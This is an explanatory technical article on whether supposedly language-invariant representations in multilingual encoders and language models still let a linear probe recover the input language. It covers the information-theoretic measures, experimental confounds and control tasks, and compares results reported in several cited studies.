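# Recovering the Input Language from Supposedly Language-Invariant Representations with a Linear Probe

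## What is a language-invariant representation, and what does a linear probe test?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages with one shared set of weights. It turns text into lists of numbers, called representations. Researchers often call these representations language-invariant (or language-agnostic, or language-neutral), meaning roughly that they record what a sentence means but not which language it is in. If English and Spanish sentences with the same meaning have the same representation, a system that learned a task from English examples can also do it in Spanish, without labelled Spanish data.

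Researchers can check whether a representation still contains information about the input language by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the language from the representation's numbers alone. Its predictions are usually almost perfect, even on models whose developers describe them as language-agnostic. These results mostly don't contradict that description, because "invariant" covers several different claims and the probe tests only one of them.

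### Sentences as vectors

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a sentence such as "The cat is sleeping on the sofa", or its Spanish translation "El gato duerme en el sofá", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer recomputes a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens in the sentence. After several layers, the vector for "sofá" therefore depends on the whole sentence as well as on the word. A representation is the vector that a model computes for a token or a text, either at a given layer or as its final output.

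Sentences differ in length, so their sets of token vectors are awkward to compare. A sentence embedding represents the whole sentence as a single vector. One common method is to average the token vectors. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, do this at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. Another method puts a special marker token at the start of the sentence and keeps only that token's final vector. Researchers mostly compare embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

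The cat sentence and its translation are parallel sentences, which are translations of the same sentence into two or more languages. Experiments here use parallel sentences because they keep the meaning nearly fixed while the language changes. Translations are never exact. English marks the cat's sleep as in progress, for example, while the plain Spanish present "duerme" can also mean "sleeps". But if somebody compared English football reports with Spanish recipes, a difference between the vectors could just as well come from the topic as from the language. Two standard collections of parallel sentences are Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings, and FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in about 200 languages.

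### Encoders that match translations

Some models earn the label "language-agnostic" through their training. An early and still widely used example is LaBSE, a Google encoder for 109 languages, which Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, trained on a ranking task. The network embeds a batch of N sentences x₁ … x_N and, separately, their translations y₁ … y_N. It then scores each sentence against every translation in the batch with a similarity function s, and the loss for sentence i is

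−log [ exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₙ exp s(xᵢ, yₙ) ].

This loss is small when the true translation scores well above the other N − 1 candidates. During training, Feng and colleagues also subtract a margin of 0.3 from the true pair's score, so it has to beat the others by a clear amount. They tested the model mainly on retrieval, which means picking a sentence's English translation out of a pool. On Tatoeba, which covers 112 languages, LaBSE found the right translation 83.7% of the time, against 65.5% for the best earlier system, even though more than 30 of those languages had no explicit training data.

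Meta describes SONAR as language-agnostic in its name, which stands for "Sentence-level multimOdal and laNguage-Agnostic Representations". Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built one text encoder for 200 languages, speech encoders that map into the same space, and a decoder that turns a vector back into text. They started from NLLB, Meta's translation model, and averaged its encoder outputs into a single vector, which is the decoder's only input from the encoder. The training loss has three parts: translation into another language, the squared distance between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector (weight 0.1), and reconstruction of a corrupted sentence (weight 0.01).

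Duquenne and colleagues point out that translation training alone does not force translations to lie close together, which is why the distance term is included. A deep decoder can learn to turn two distant points into the same English sentence. Reconstruction works against keeping translations close. When the researchers added plain reconstruction at full weight to the translation loss, the error rate in matching translations rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, and they concluded that the model was no longer learning language-agnostic representations. This suggests that they consider a space language-agnostic to the extent that sentences can be matched to their translations in it.

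Their tests fit this reading. The main one, xsim, checks whether the English sentence with the vector most similar to each non-English sentence's is its translation. A harder version, xsim++, adds decoys made by changing a number, a named entity or a causal relation in the English sentences. Across 200 languages, SONAR's error rates are 1.4% on xsim and 15.2% on xsim++. On the 98 languages that LaBSE also covers, which is the fairer comparison, SONAR gets 0.1% and 9.3% against LaBSE's 1.5% and 15.4%. The other test is translation from the single vector. Into English, SONAR scores 32.7 on spBLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while NLLB scores 35.2 with access to every token vector. So the vector retains a lot of the content, although Duquenne and colleagues warn that a fluent decoder can fill some gaps by itself.

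Meta has built on this space. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the next sentence as a SONAR vector rather than word by word, and called the units it works with "language- and modality-agnostic". In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for SONAR's successor, OmniSONAR. It compresses a sentence into 1,024 numbers, and its training data spans more than 4,200 language varieties. They first built a space for 200 languages, using both translation and a ranking loss like LaBSE's. They then trained a second encoder to place sentences from the remaining languages at the existing positions of their translations.

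| Test | LaBSE | SONAR | OmniSONAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xsim error, FLORES-200 | 10.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| xsim++ error, FLORES-200 | 36.3% | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| xsim error, Bible text in 1,560 languages | 80.3% | 68.7% | 3.9% |

These comparisons come from Janeiro and colleagues, and LaBSE's scores are lower because it doesn't cover many of the languages. OmniSONAR's encoder normally receives the name of the language before the sentence, so the input already contains the label that a probe would try to recover. The encoder also accepts an "unspecified language" prefix, which would allow a much fairer probe and barely raises retrieval error (xsim++ goes from 6.1% to 6.4%).

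Neither retrieval nor translation tests whether the language can still be recovered from the vector. In xsim, every candidate is in English, so a trace of English in the candidates' vectors gives none of them an advantage.

### Language models with a shared middle

General-purpose language models are mostly not explicitly trained to match translations, so the claim that their representations are language-invariant rests on what researchers have found inside them. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) summarise a common picture with three stages: early layers map the input language into a shared concept space, middle layers process the concepts, and late layers map the result into the output language.

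They also tested this by intervening on the model, EuroLLM-1.7B. They prompted it to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but overwrote its internal vectors at that word with an average of vectors for "mill" taken from prompts between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model then produces "moulin", French for mill, the borrowed vectors must have carried the concept in a form the model could use to produce French. Across 256 pairs of concepts and 26 snapshots from training, accuracy with the replaced vectors matched or beat ordinary translation for most language pairs, starting early in training. Körner and colleagues caution that how well a language fits the shared space depends on its share of the training data, and that some apparent gains were only changes in behavior, such as translating a word that the model would otherwise have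 copied.

Other work is more skeptical about how general this is. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports that concept sharing between English and Mandarin is not universal and depends heavily on how a model was trained. Martins and Dunn object to calling middle layers "language-agnostic" at all, arguing that language identity (the label for the input's language) remains recoverable at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B.

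### The linear probe

The procedure behind that objection has five steps.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay fixed, so the probe has to work with whatever the representations already contain.
2. Run sentences with known languages through the model and record the vector z for each one, at one chosen layer.
3. Fit the classifier softmax(Wz + b). With K languages, W is a table with one row of weights per language and b holds one constant per language, so Wz + b is a list of K scores. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives K probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts W and b, and nothing else, to make the correct language probable.
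4. Test the probe on held-out sentences, meaning ones that played no part in the fitting.
5. Compare its accuracy with chance, which is 1/K when all K languages are equally common.

With only English and Spanish, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z and predicts one language if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The probe is linear because the boundary between the two predictions is flat. Chance accuracy is 50% for two balanced languages and 0.5% for 200, so with 200 languages even a modest-looking accuracy would be far above chance. If the languages are unbalanced, 1/K is the wrong baseline, because a probe on data that is 90% English gets 90% accuracy by predicting English every time.

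A probe's test sentences need to be chosen carefully. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) describes a probe for 13 languages (chance 7.7%) on models that embed images and captions together. The training and test captions came from different image collections, so the probe could not rely on quirks of a single collection. If the data includes parallel sentences, all translations of a sentence should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the training data will contain a near-duplicate of a test sentence under a different label.

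Researchers can repeat the probing at several depths. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes separate linear layers for the embeddings from an early, a middle and the last layer of LaBSE and the language model Qwen-2.5. Comparing the results across depths provides evidence about the claim that middle layers are shared.

A probe that clearly beats chance shows that information about the language is present. Failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a linear rule fitted on that amount of data found nothing, and a more flexible classifier might still succeed. Even when the language is easy to decode, the model may not use that information when it produces text, a point that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) stresses.

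### Information without a particular classifier

Accuracy depends on the choice of classifier, but entropy, mutual information and total variation distance can describe how much a representation reveals about the input language without reference to one. To illustrate all three, suppose a collection of sentences is half English and half Spanish, and the representation is a single number z that is either 0 or 1. The value of z is 1 for 80% of the English sentences and 20% of the Spanish sentences.

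Entropy measures uncertainty about the language L before anyone looks at z:

H(L) = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the share of language l. For the half-and-half collection this is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A collection that is 90% English has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since there is less left to find out. With 200 equally common languages it is about 7.6 bits.

Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the representation Z:

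I(L; Z) = H(L) − H(L | Z),

where H(L | Z) is the average entropy that remains once z is known. In the toy example, seeing z = 1 makes English 80% likely, and seeing z = 0 makes Spanish 80% likely. Either way 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. Someone who guesses English whenever z is 1 will be right 80% of the time. It is worth noticing how far apart those numbers are: 80% accuracy on two languages sounds like most of the way to certainty, but it goes with little more than a quarter of the available information.

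Total variation distance compares the languages' distributions directly. Write P for the distribution of z over English sentences and Q for its distribution over Spanish ones. Then

d(P, Q) = sup_E |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

The first formula gives the largest difference in probability between the two languages over all sets of outcomes E. The second adds up the absolute differences over all values of z and halves the total. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Here the difference is largest for the outcome z = 1, which has probability 0.8 in English and 0.2 in Spanish, so the distance is 0.6. The second formula gives the same result, ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

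For two languages that both occur in the data, mutual information is zero exactly when total variation distance is zero. When they are zero, z has the same distribution for both languages, and no classifier of any kind can predict the language from z better than guessing.

### Three senses of invariance

Structural invariance means that translations get nearby or matching positions in the space, so that they retrieve one another. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey of the field, give it a weak and a strong form. Let uᵢ be the vector of an English sentence, vᵢ the vector of its Spanish translation, and s a similarity function. Weak alignment requires

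s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, vⱼ) for every other Spanish sentence j.

Weak alignment requires the English cat sentence to be closer to the Spanish cat sentence than to any other Spanish sentence. Strong alignment also requires that s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, uⱼ), meaning that the English sentence must be closer to its Spanish translation than to any other English sentence. The xsim test measures the weak form. Both forms concern ranking, and as *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) notes, the similarity between a sentence and its translation need not be large in absolute terms for alignment to hold.

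Functional invariance means that the later parts of the model treat translations alike, even if small differences remain between their vectors. Hämmerl and colleagues explain that this is possible because the final prediction usually comes from a linear layer on top of the encoder. That layer can give a lot of weight to features that matter for the task and little to features that differ by language, so it can work even if the vectors still encode the language. Janeiro and colleagues tested functional invariance by training a topic classifier on French sentences only and applying it to 199 other languages. On average, the classifier kept 99.4% of its French accuracy with OmniSONAR vectors, 92.3% with SONAR and 80.6% with LaBSE. The patching experiment on EuroLLM is also a functional test, since its outcome is the text the model writes.

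Structural gains do not reliably bring functional ones. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained the encoder XLM-R to represent translated sentences more similarly, then taught it sentence classification in English and measured its accuracy in nine other languages. The extra alignment added 10 to 15 percentage points when they froze the encoder and trained only the final layer, but changed accuracy by at most one point when they trained the whole network on the English task. Without the extra alignment, accuracy was 72% with the frozen encoder and 88% with the whole network trained. Across their experiments, distances and retrieval scores were poor predictors of whether alignment would help.

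A language probe tests for informational invariance, which means that the representation has zero mutual information with language identity. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, formalize this with a tolerance. They call a map from sentences to vectors "ε-universal" if the total variation distance between any two languages' distributions of vectors is at most ε, with ε = 0 for perfect invariance. If a probe reliably beats chance, the representation is not informationally invariant for the sentences tested, but it may still be structurally or functionally invariant. Leakage is any information about the language that remains in a representation described as invariant.

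Hämmerl and colleagues call making a language classifier fail an "even stricter goal" than strong alignment. That seems right as a description of how hard it is to achieve in a useful model, but neither condition logically implies the other. The definition from Zhao and colleagues compares whole distributions, so it doesn't test whether a sentence lands near its own translation. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would reveal nothing about the language, but it would be useless for retrieval. Duquenne and colleagues mention that this failure, known as collapse, can result from training that minimises the distance between translations with nothing to keep different sentences apart.

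The terms structural, functional and informational are not standard. This section uses them to separate claims that authors group together under "language-agnostic", "language-invariant" or "language-neutral". For instance, *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes language-agnostic representations as encoding content "independent of language identity", so that similar concepts from different languages are near each other. The first half reads as an informational claim and the second as a structural one. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) used both sentence retrieval and language classifiers to examine an early multilingual encoder. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) called such representations "only moderately" language-neutral. Retrieval scores and mutual information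 can both express degrees of neutrality, but a representation can score high on retrieval while its mutual information with the language is far from zero.

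## How accurately can a probe tell the language, and is it really reading language?

On recent language models, linear probes usually identify the input language with more than 90% accuracy at almost every layer. The language is much harder to recover from the final vectors of LaBSE, which is trained to give translations similar vectors, but a probe still does far better than chance. High accuracy shows that the vectors differ between languages. Unless the experiment controls for topics, names and sentence lengths, the probe may be detecting differences in these rather than the language itself.

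### Probe accuracy layer by layer

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) trained probes on six open-weight models to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese, so chance accuracy is 20%. The sentences came from XNLI, a collection of English sentences with translations, with 5,000 per language for training and 2,500 for validation. At every layer (268 in total, by their count), Kim and Lee fitted both a linear probe and an MLP, a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries between languages. If the MLP did much better, the vectors would contain language information in a form that a linear rule can't use.

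| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Last layer | All layers, linear | All layers, MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
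| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9% | 93.4% | 88.4% | 85.5% | 89.9% |

Averaged over the six models, the MLP beats the linear probe by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of that gap comes from GPT-OSS-20B, where the MLP leads by 4.5 points overall and by 8.5 points on Chinese. At that model's last layer, the linear probe recognises only 59.2% of Chinese sentences, so Kim and Lee slightly overstate their result when they write that accuracy exceeds 90% in every model at every layer after the first set of vectors. Their headline average of 99.8% is also higher than any of the all-layer averages in their table, perhaps because those averages include layer 0.

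Layer 0 holds the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any processing. Accuracy there is at chance, then rises by about 76 points one layer later. Kim and Lee take this to suggest that separating languages is a mechanism inherent in the architecture, but the rise may simply arise because their probe receives only the vector of the sentence's final token. At layer 0, this vector depends on that token alone, because the network has not yet mixed in anything from the other words. If most inputs end in the same token, such as a full stop or a padding symbol, the probe receives the same vector in every language and cannot do better than chance.

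The layer 0 scores look like guessing. On OpenMath2-8B they are 20% for English, 40% for French, 40% for German and 0% for Spanish and Chinese. Five training runs would produce exactly this pattern if the probe answered English for every sentence in one run, French in two and German in two. The jump at layer 1 therefore probably shows when information about the language reaches the last token. The model presumably has that information earlier, as soon as it looks up the words.

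In other experiments, the language was easiest to recover near the input. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues compared LaBSE with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general language model of about the same size, on three parallel datasets: FLORES-200; NTREX-128, which covers 128 languages; and NusaX, which covers mainly languages of Indonesia. Besides a linear probe, they tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common language among the training vectors closest to a test sentence. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a classifier misses a language's sentences or assigns other languages' sentences to it.

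| Model and layer | Linear probe: FLORES-200 / NTREX-128 / NusaX | Nearest neighbours: FLORES-200 / NTREX-128 / NusaX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaBSE, first | 95.1 / 93.3 / 97.3 | 88.4 / 90.4 / 81.8 |
| LaBSE, middle | 94.2 / 92.7 / 94.5 | 78.9 / 81.3 / 45.4 |
| LaBSE, last | 70.9 / 74.4 / 65.4 | 3.9 / 1.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, first | 94.2 / 91.4 / 95.6 | 83.7 / 86.1 / 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, middle | 91.8 / 90.0 / 87.1 | 55.3 / 54.7 / 25.1 |
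| Qwen2.5-0.5B, last | 92.5 / 90.3 / 88.8 | 71.7 / 81.9 / 29.4 |

The linear probe's score drops by 19 to 32 points from LaBSE's first layer to its last, where the ranking loss applies, so alignment training does seem to make the language harder to extract. But the probe still reaches an F1 of 71 on around 200 languages, so the vectors retain a lot of information about the language. Nearest-neighbour scores on the same vectors would badly understate how much. The two classifiers' scores can differ this much because a linear probe can put a large weight on a direction in which the vectors barely vary, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier uses a distance that adds up the differences in all directions.

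Lopo and colleagues conclude that the more closely a layer aligns translations, the less information about the language it retains. This roughly holds within each model. It doesn't hold between them: translations have an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in Qwen's middle layer and 0.75 in LaBSE's last layer, yet the language is much easier to recover from Qwen. (Raw cosine similarities aren't fully comparable across models, since in some models all vectors point in roughly the same direction.)

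*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* reported similar findings earlier. Its best classifier on vectors from mBERT, an early multilingual encoder, slightly outperformed fastText, a dedicated language identifier that scored 91.8% after retraining on the same data. Subtracting each language's average vector made the language considerably harder to identify and greatly improved translation retrieval.

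### What else differs between the languages

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be the property it is meant to detect. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) describes probes for a different label, a language learner's proficiency, predicted from an essay's representation. The probes were trained on 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, using seven embedding models and five kinds of linear and nonlinear probe. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the official grades averaged 0.587 when the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays, but 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training.

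A baseline predicted the grade from three surface measurements: essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes beat this baseline by 0.141 in the first test but by only 0.043 in the second, so most of what they had learned beyond these measurements did not carry over to new collections.

The collections differ in language, exam questions, grading methods and mix of grades. In the Italian one, for example, 775 of the 806 essays fall into two adjacent grades, so a probe that identifies Italian can predict the grade fairly well without detecting anything about proficiency. Language was one of the shortcuts to the grade here. A language probe might similarly use the topic or source of the text as a shortcut to the language.

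Language probes probably transfer to new data better than proficiency probes, because nearly every sentence has one clear language, whereas proficiency is a matter of degree and graders disagree about it. The probes in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* reached 99.8% on one model, even though they were trained on machine-translated captions and tested on a separate collection. Transfer still needs testing each time, and several more specific confounds need their own controls.

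Parallel sentences have the same topic in every language, so topic can't explain the results from XNLI or FLORES-200. For languages with too little parallel text, the alternative is to test on several kinds of text. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) describes a text classifier for closely related varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, and uses separate test sets to distinguish the effect of the domain from the effect of unequal class sizes.

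Names cause a narrower version of the same problem, because text originally written in German will mention more people called Müller. Parallel sentences mostly solve this too, but some names change in translation, as when London becomes Londres in Spanish. The usual control is to replace names with a placeholder. The Romansh researchers prepared two versions of the same 487,172 training samples, one with names and one without, so that only the names differ. In the related task of detecting machine-translated text, Chen and Toral (2025) report that classifiers can use names as a shortcut, and that masking names lowers their performance.

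A drop in accuracy after masking the names shows that the classifier had been using them, but it doesn't show what the remaining accuracy depends on. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) specifies a more informative design for an experiment on matching speech to translated text. It uses three altered versions of each sentence: one with different names, one with the names masked, and one containing only the names. Testing a language probe on the names-only version would show how accurately it can identify the language from names alone.

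**Length and tokenization.** *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) sampled 20 sentences per language from collections of books. The English sentences averaged 19.8 tokens, the German ones 59.5 and the Finnish ones 57.5. Guessing "English" for every sentence under 35 tokens would work quite well, even with no knowledge of English. The English sentences in the samples may be shorter, or the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) may cut German and Finnish words into more pieces.

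Parallel sentences are not enough to rule this out, because the same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another. A better control is to select sentences so that token counts have the same distribution in every language. Reporting the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the token count also helps, as Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did with their surface baseline. If that classifier gets 60% and the probe gets 99%, length is not the main explanation.

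**Script** is not obviously a confound. A probe that identifies Chinese by its characters has still identified Chinese, which counts as leakage if the question is whether the representation is informationally invariant. Script matters for the stronger claim that the model represents languages themselves, beyond the symbols used to write them. Researchers can test that claim with languages that share a script, or by first transliterating all the text into one script.

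Kim and Lee's linear probe averages over 94% on each of Spanish, French and German in five of the six models, even though these languages share the Latin alphabet with English. Chinese has the lowest score in four of the six models. A probe that relied mainly on script would score higher on Chinese than on the languages that share an alphabet.

Kim and Lee reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Each language's row of weights in a linear probe is a direction in the representation space. They assigned each token in the model's vocabulary to the language whose direction was most similar to the token's vector, then checked what share of those tokens belonged to that language. The share was about 2% or less for Spanish, French and German, and they conclude that the probe's directions don't reflect surface features. This is much weaker evidence, because they determined a token's language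 from its characters and accents. Such a rule would not count common words without accents, such as "casa" and "Haus", as Spanish or German.

Translated text differs from text originally written in the same language, a difference researchers call translationese. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the general effects of translation from "interference", the marks a particular source language leaves. These differences are subtle to people, but in *Lost in Translation, and Found* (2026), fine-tuned language models distinguished original from translated English with an F1 of 94. Pretrained models picked up the relevant features even without fine-tuning.

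In many parallel collections, the English sentences are originals and all the others are translations, so a probe could pick out English by detecting whether a sentence was translated rather than what language it is in. This might inflate accuracy on English, but it helps little in telling Spanish from French when both are translated from the same English source. One solution is to use sentences translated from a language outside the set being probed, so that the probe sees only translations. Another is to balance the data, with half the pairs translated in each direction.

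An older result suggests that these marks can survive translation. In *What do Language Representations Really Represent?*, Bjerva, Östling and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on English translations of texts from many languages, learning one vector for each source language. Although all the text was English, similar source languages ended up with similar vectors, and the similarity tracked grammatical structure more closely than family relationships. The signal was faint. By the same logic, a multilingual model that converted every input into something English-like internally could still keep enough of the original language for a probe to detect.

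**Training and test splits.** Standard practice is to keep near-duplicates of training examples out of the test set. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) describes a classifier for translated paragraphs that uses ten folds, with all paragraphs from a book in the same fold, so the classifier is never tested on a book it was trained on. Each of a paragraph's n translations gets a weight of 1/n, so that often-translated paragraphs don't dominate. For a language probe on parallel data, the equivalent is to keep each whole document and its translations in the same fold.

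When translations of one sentence fall on both sides of the split, measured accuracy tends to drop. Suppose the training set contains the English, French and German versions of the cat sentence, and the test set contains the Spanish one. A classifier that has memorised the content will predict English, French or German, all of which are wrong. This probably explains why the nearest-neighbour score for LaBSE on NusaX is 0.0, which is worse than random guessing. The closest vectors to a test sentence are its translations, and none of them has the right label. Duplicates within one language, such as two passages from the same Spanish novel, inflate accuracy instead.

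### Control tasks, and the case for the strongest probe

Even with clean data, a flexible enough probe could learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem with parts of speech, where a probe might memorise that "walk" is a verb. In their own study of parts of speech, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how well it does.

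A version for language could use the words "cat", "sleeps", "sofa", "gato", "duerme" and "sofá". The real task is to predict from a word's vector whether the word is English or Spanish. In the control task, one coin flip per word decides its label, so "cat", "duerme" and "sofá" might get 1 and the rest 0. Each word keeps its label in every sentence, in training and in testing. Knowing which words are Spanish doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

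Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 99% on the real task and 95% on the control, with a realistic vocabulary of thousands of words, its selectivity is 4 points. The probe can evidently memorise a list of words, so the 99% is poor evidence that the vectors mark Spanish words as Spanish in some general way. If it had scored 60% on the control, its selectivity would be 39 points and the evidence would be much better. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs at similar accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason linear probes are popular.

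This recipe doesn't transfer directly to sentence embeddings. Words recur across sentences, but whole sentences rarely do, so a probe trained with a random label for each sentence learns nothing it can use on the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the recipe. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning lead to success more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position.

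The researchers therefore trained one control probe on random labels that were the same for all states at a given position, and another on the real labels after shuffling them among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases. Similarly, to test how much of a language probe's accuracy sentence length can account for, one could shuffle the language labels among sentences with the same number of tokens and retrain the probe.

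High accuracy on a control task can reflect a rich representation as well as a powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting a model. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it would be the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that the representation does contain information about the random labels. The vector for "cat" contains the information that the word is "cat", and the control label follows from that.

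Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go further and reject the preference for simple probes. In their view, the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information. In the notation for language identity L and representation Z, any probe q gives a lower bound,

I(L; Z) ≥ H(L) − H_q(L | Z),

where H_q(L | Z) is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct language. The gap between the two sides is the probe's own error. A better probe has a smaller gap, so researchers should use the best one they can find, however complex. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has "just learned the task" is a false choice, because a probe can only learn to predict the label from information in its input.

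Pimentel and colleagues also point out that processing a sentence can't add information about its language, and can't remove any if no two sentences get identical vectors. A competent reader can nearly always name the language of a sentence, so nearly all of that information should be available to an ideal classifier from almost any encoder's output. A successful probe therefore confirms something we could have worked out in advance. They accept that this makes ordinary probing look less well founded, and they call for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

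"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces the control task with a control function, which turns the representation into a version that contains less information. The gain is how much more information the original representation has about the property being probed. The paper compared vectors from BERT, a widely used encoder, with vectors that identify each word without its context. BERT gave higher estimates of part-of-speech information in only five of eleven languages, because most of that information was already in the word. The same is likely true of language identity, since a list of a sentence's words is usually enough to identify the language.

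I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

Pimentel and colleagues are right that the strongest available probe is the proper test of the claim that a representation carries no information about the language. For Chinese sentences in GPT-OSS-20B, that means using the MLP's 80.1% average rather than the linear probe's 71.6%. But a strong probe's success is little evidence that a model marks language in a simple and general way, and selectivity is more relevant to that claim.

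### Measurements without a trained language probe

Another way to avoid arguments about probe capacity is to train no classifier. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses a test from speech research that needs only distances between vectors. Each trial takes three sentences, A, B and X, and checks whether X is closer to A or to B.

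To test for language, A and B are translations of each other, and X has a different meaning but is in the same language as A. For example:

- X: "The cat is sleeping on the sofa."
- A: "The train is late."
- B: "El tren llega tarde."

The trial counts as a success if X is closer to A than to B, and the score is the share of successes over many such triplets. A and B mean the same thing, so meaning gives no reason for X to be closer to either. If translations had identical vectors, A and B would always tie, so a score reliably above 0.5 means that language affects the distances. A second test varies meaning instead of language. X is the English cat sentence, A is its Spanish translation, and B is a Spanish sentence about something else. Success on this test shows that the space reflects meaning across languages, much as a retrieval test does.

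de Seyssel and colleagues ran both tests on a retrained version of XLM-R with saved snapshots from throughout its training. They covered 36 languages, which make 630 pairs, with about 100,000 triplets per pair for each test, and represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors. As a check, they held the language constant across all three sentences, and the language score fell to about 0.5 as it should.

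Both scores, averaged over layers, stayed above 0.5 at every snapshot. The language score fell quickly early in training and then partly recovered, while the meaning score rose steadily. In the finished model, the language score was highest in the lower layers, declined with depth, levelled off, and rose again at the last layer. Language pairs that were easier to tell apart tended to have lower meaning scores (rank correlation −0.83). The same trade-off was weaker across layers (−0.66), so a layer can score reasonably well on both.

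A linear probe may still recover the language when the ABX score falls. ABX, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, depends on distances over the whole vector, while a probe can use a few directions that hardly affect those distances. ABX is the better of the two distance tests because neither A nor B is a translation of X, which avoids the problem behind LaBSE's score of 0.0. But it controls only for meaning, so script, tokenisation and translation style can still bring X closer to A.

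Other research tries to identify a model's latent language, the language it is "working in" partway through its layers. Unlike the input language, the latent language has no known right answer to train a probe on. A model given a French prompt might pass through an English-like state before replying in French. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared two ways of estimating the latent language, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

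The representation-based method identifies the language from a vector's position. For each layer, the researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each language's vectors as a bell-shaped cloud, and computed the probability that a new vector belongs to each cloud. The decoding-based method uses the words the vector would produce. Its simplest form, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The researchers generated short continuations this way and passed them to a separate language identifier.

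The two methods often give different results for the same vectors. The logit lens gives much more weight to English, while the clouds give more weight to the languages involved in the task. The gap is especially clear in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, and smaller in Apertus, the most multilingual model Bayazit and colleagues highlight. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction to make middle-layer vectors resemble final ones. Compared with the logit lens, it shifts the estimate away from English and towards the task's languages, but the researchers warn that this correction may partly just predict the language of the final output.

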